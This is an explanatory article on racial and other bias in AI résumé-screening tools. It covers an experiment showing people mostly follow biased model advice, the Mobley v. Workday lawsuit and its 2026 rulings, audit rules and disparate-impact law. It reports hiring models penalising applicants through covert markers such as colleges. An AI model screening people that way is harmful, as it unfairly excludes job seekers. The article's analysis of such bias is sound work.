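| Only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
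| Only the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the advice. They resisted severely biased advice slightly, but still mostly followed it. They did so whichever group the advice favoured, so a model that favoured Black applicants would pass on that preference too.

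The experiment's design probably made people more willing to follow the advice than a recruiter would be. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the model without choosing a clearly worse one. They also had little time and no stake in who got the job. A recruiter with a clearly better candidate might ignore a bad recommendation. But audits of models found that names matter mostly for borderline applicants, for whom the experiment is fairly realistic.

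### Attempts to make people more independent

Participants who took an Implicit Association Test before seeing any résumés relied less on stereotypes about race and status in their choices than those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, for example, their preference for Black candidates over white ones was about 13 percent higher.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could help people resist biased advice. The evidence is thin, because the overall pattern was significant but no individual comparison was, and the significant effect concerned the status of the job, not the advice. It suggests the test changed which candidates people preferred, but not that it made them less likely to follow a biased model.

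Participants' test scores, hiring experience and knowledge of AI made no clear difference, but their opinion of the advice did. When severe bias matched the usual stereotype, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and the others for low-status ones, people who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 percent. They changed them by 49 percent when severe bias ran against the stereotype. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one, though this analysis was exploratory.

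### Intended discrimination and unequal effect

American employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group. Disparate impact means using a practice that seems neutral but harms one group disproportionately, unless the employer can show that the job requires it.

The distinction matters for covert markers because a model has no motive for a court to examine. If software rejects applicants who list a certain college, and most of those applicants are Black, one of them can challenge the unequal effect without proving that anyone meant to exclude Black people. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases based on unequal effects low priority. The order didn't repeal the laws, and private lawsuits have continued.

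The most closely watched of these cases is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, according to the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the claim of unequal effect go ahead.

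Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements, and that it doesn't train them to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the tools could still affect groups unequally, since a model can respond to a college or a club without being trained to identify race. It is also unclear whether attending Morehouse would help or hurt an applicant. The open models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, though Workday's tools may behave differently.

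### The June 2026 ruling

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let several more claims against Workday proceed. According to HR Dive, applicants who live outside California can sue under the state's discrimination law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

The judge also allowed a claim about indirect markers. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and then screen people out (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The judge dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's claim of racial bias, but only because the plaintiff had added it without permission, and this did not affect Mobley's claim about race.

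The ruling decided only which allegations the plaintiffs may pursue, so none of this establishes that the tools discriminated. The plaintiffs have since asked the court to let them represent a much larger class of applicants. Workday opposes this and, in its November filings, calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

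Workday's defence relies on recruiters making the final decision. If they usually follow the software, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did, their involvement doesn't remove its effect. An online experiment can't show whether real recruiters do the same.

### Whether removing names is enough

Removing names from résumés doesn't by itself satisfy a rule against unequal effects. Such a rule concerns who passes the screening, and other markers left on the résumé can still affect that. Removing names may make intentional discrimination harder, but an employer could still use one of those markers as a substitute for race.

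New York City's Local Law 144 also requires a check of results. Employers that use automated screening tools, including those that delete applicants' names, must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The callback rates that Kline and colleagues found at large employers would give Black applicants a ratio of 23.0 / 25.1, or 0.92.

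Penalties under the New York law reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 Wall Street Journal article that found few companies were complying. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

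The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires human oversight. Deleting names doesn't replace that oversight, and Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that oversight alone may not correct a biased model.

### From a laboratory gap to a rate of discrimination

A gap in an experiment becomes a gap in hiring only if employers use the model and act on its output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's callback gap is 2 percentage points, 40 percent of employers with the software switch the model on, and their recruiters follow it three times out of four. If there is no other bias, the gap across all applicants to employers with the software is 2 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 points. The gap could also be larger than in the experiment if employers use stricter cut-offs or add details that bring out a bias.

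Outsiders rarely know any of these quantities. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer decides whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. A small effect could still reach many people. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024.

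Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which learned from ten years of the company's hiring data, is one of the few known cases from inside a company. It marked down CVs that mentioned all-women colleges, according to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*. This is clear evidence that a hiring system built by an employer can penalise a covert marker. But the tool predates today's assistants, and we can't tell from one case how common the problem is.

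The Workday case has produced little such evidence so far. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence for either side, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better test would compare how all applicants from each group fared before and after an employer switched a feature on.

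Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs access to the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it.
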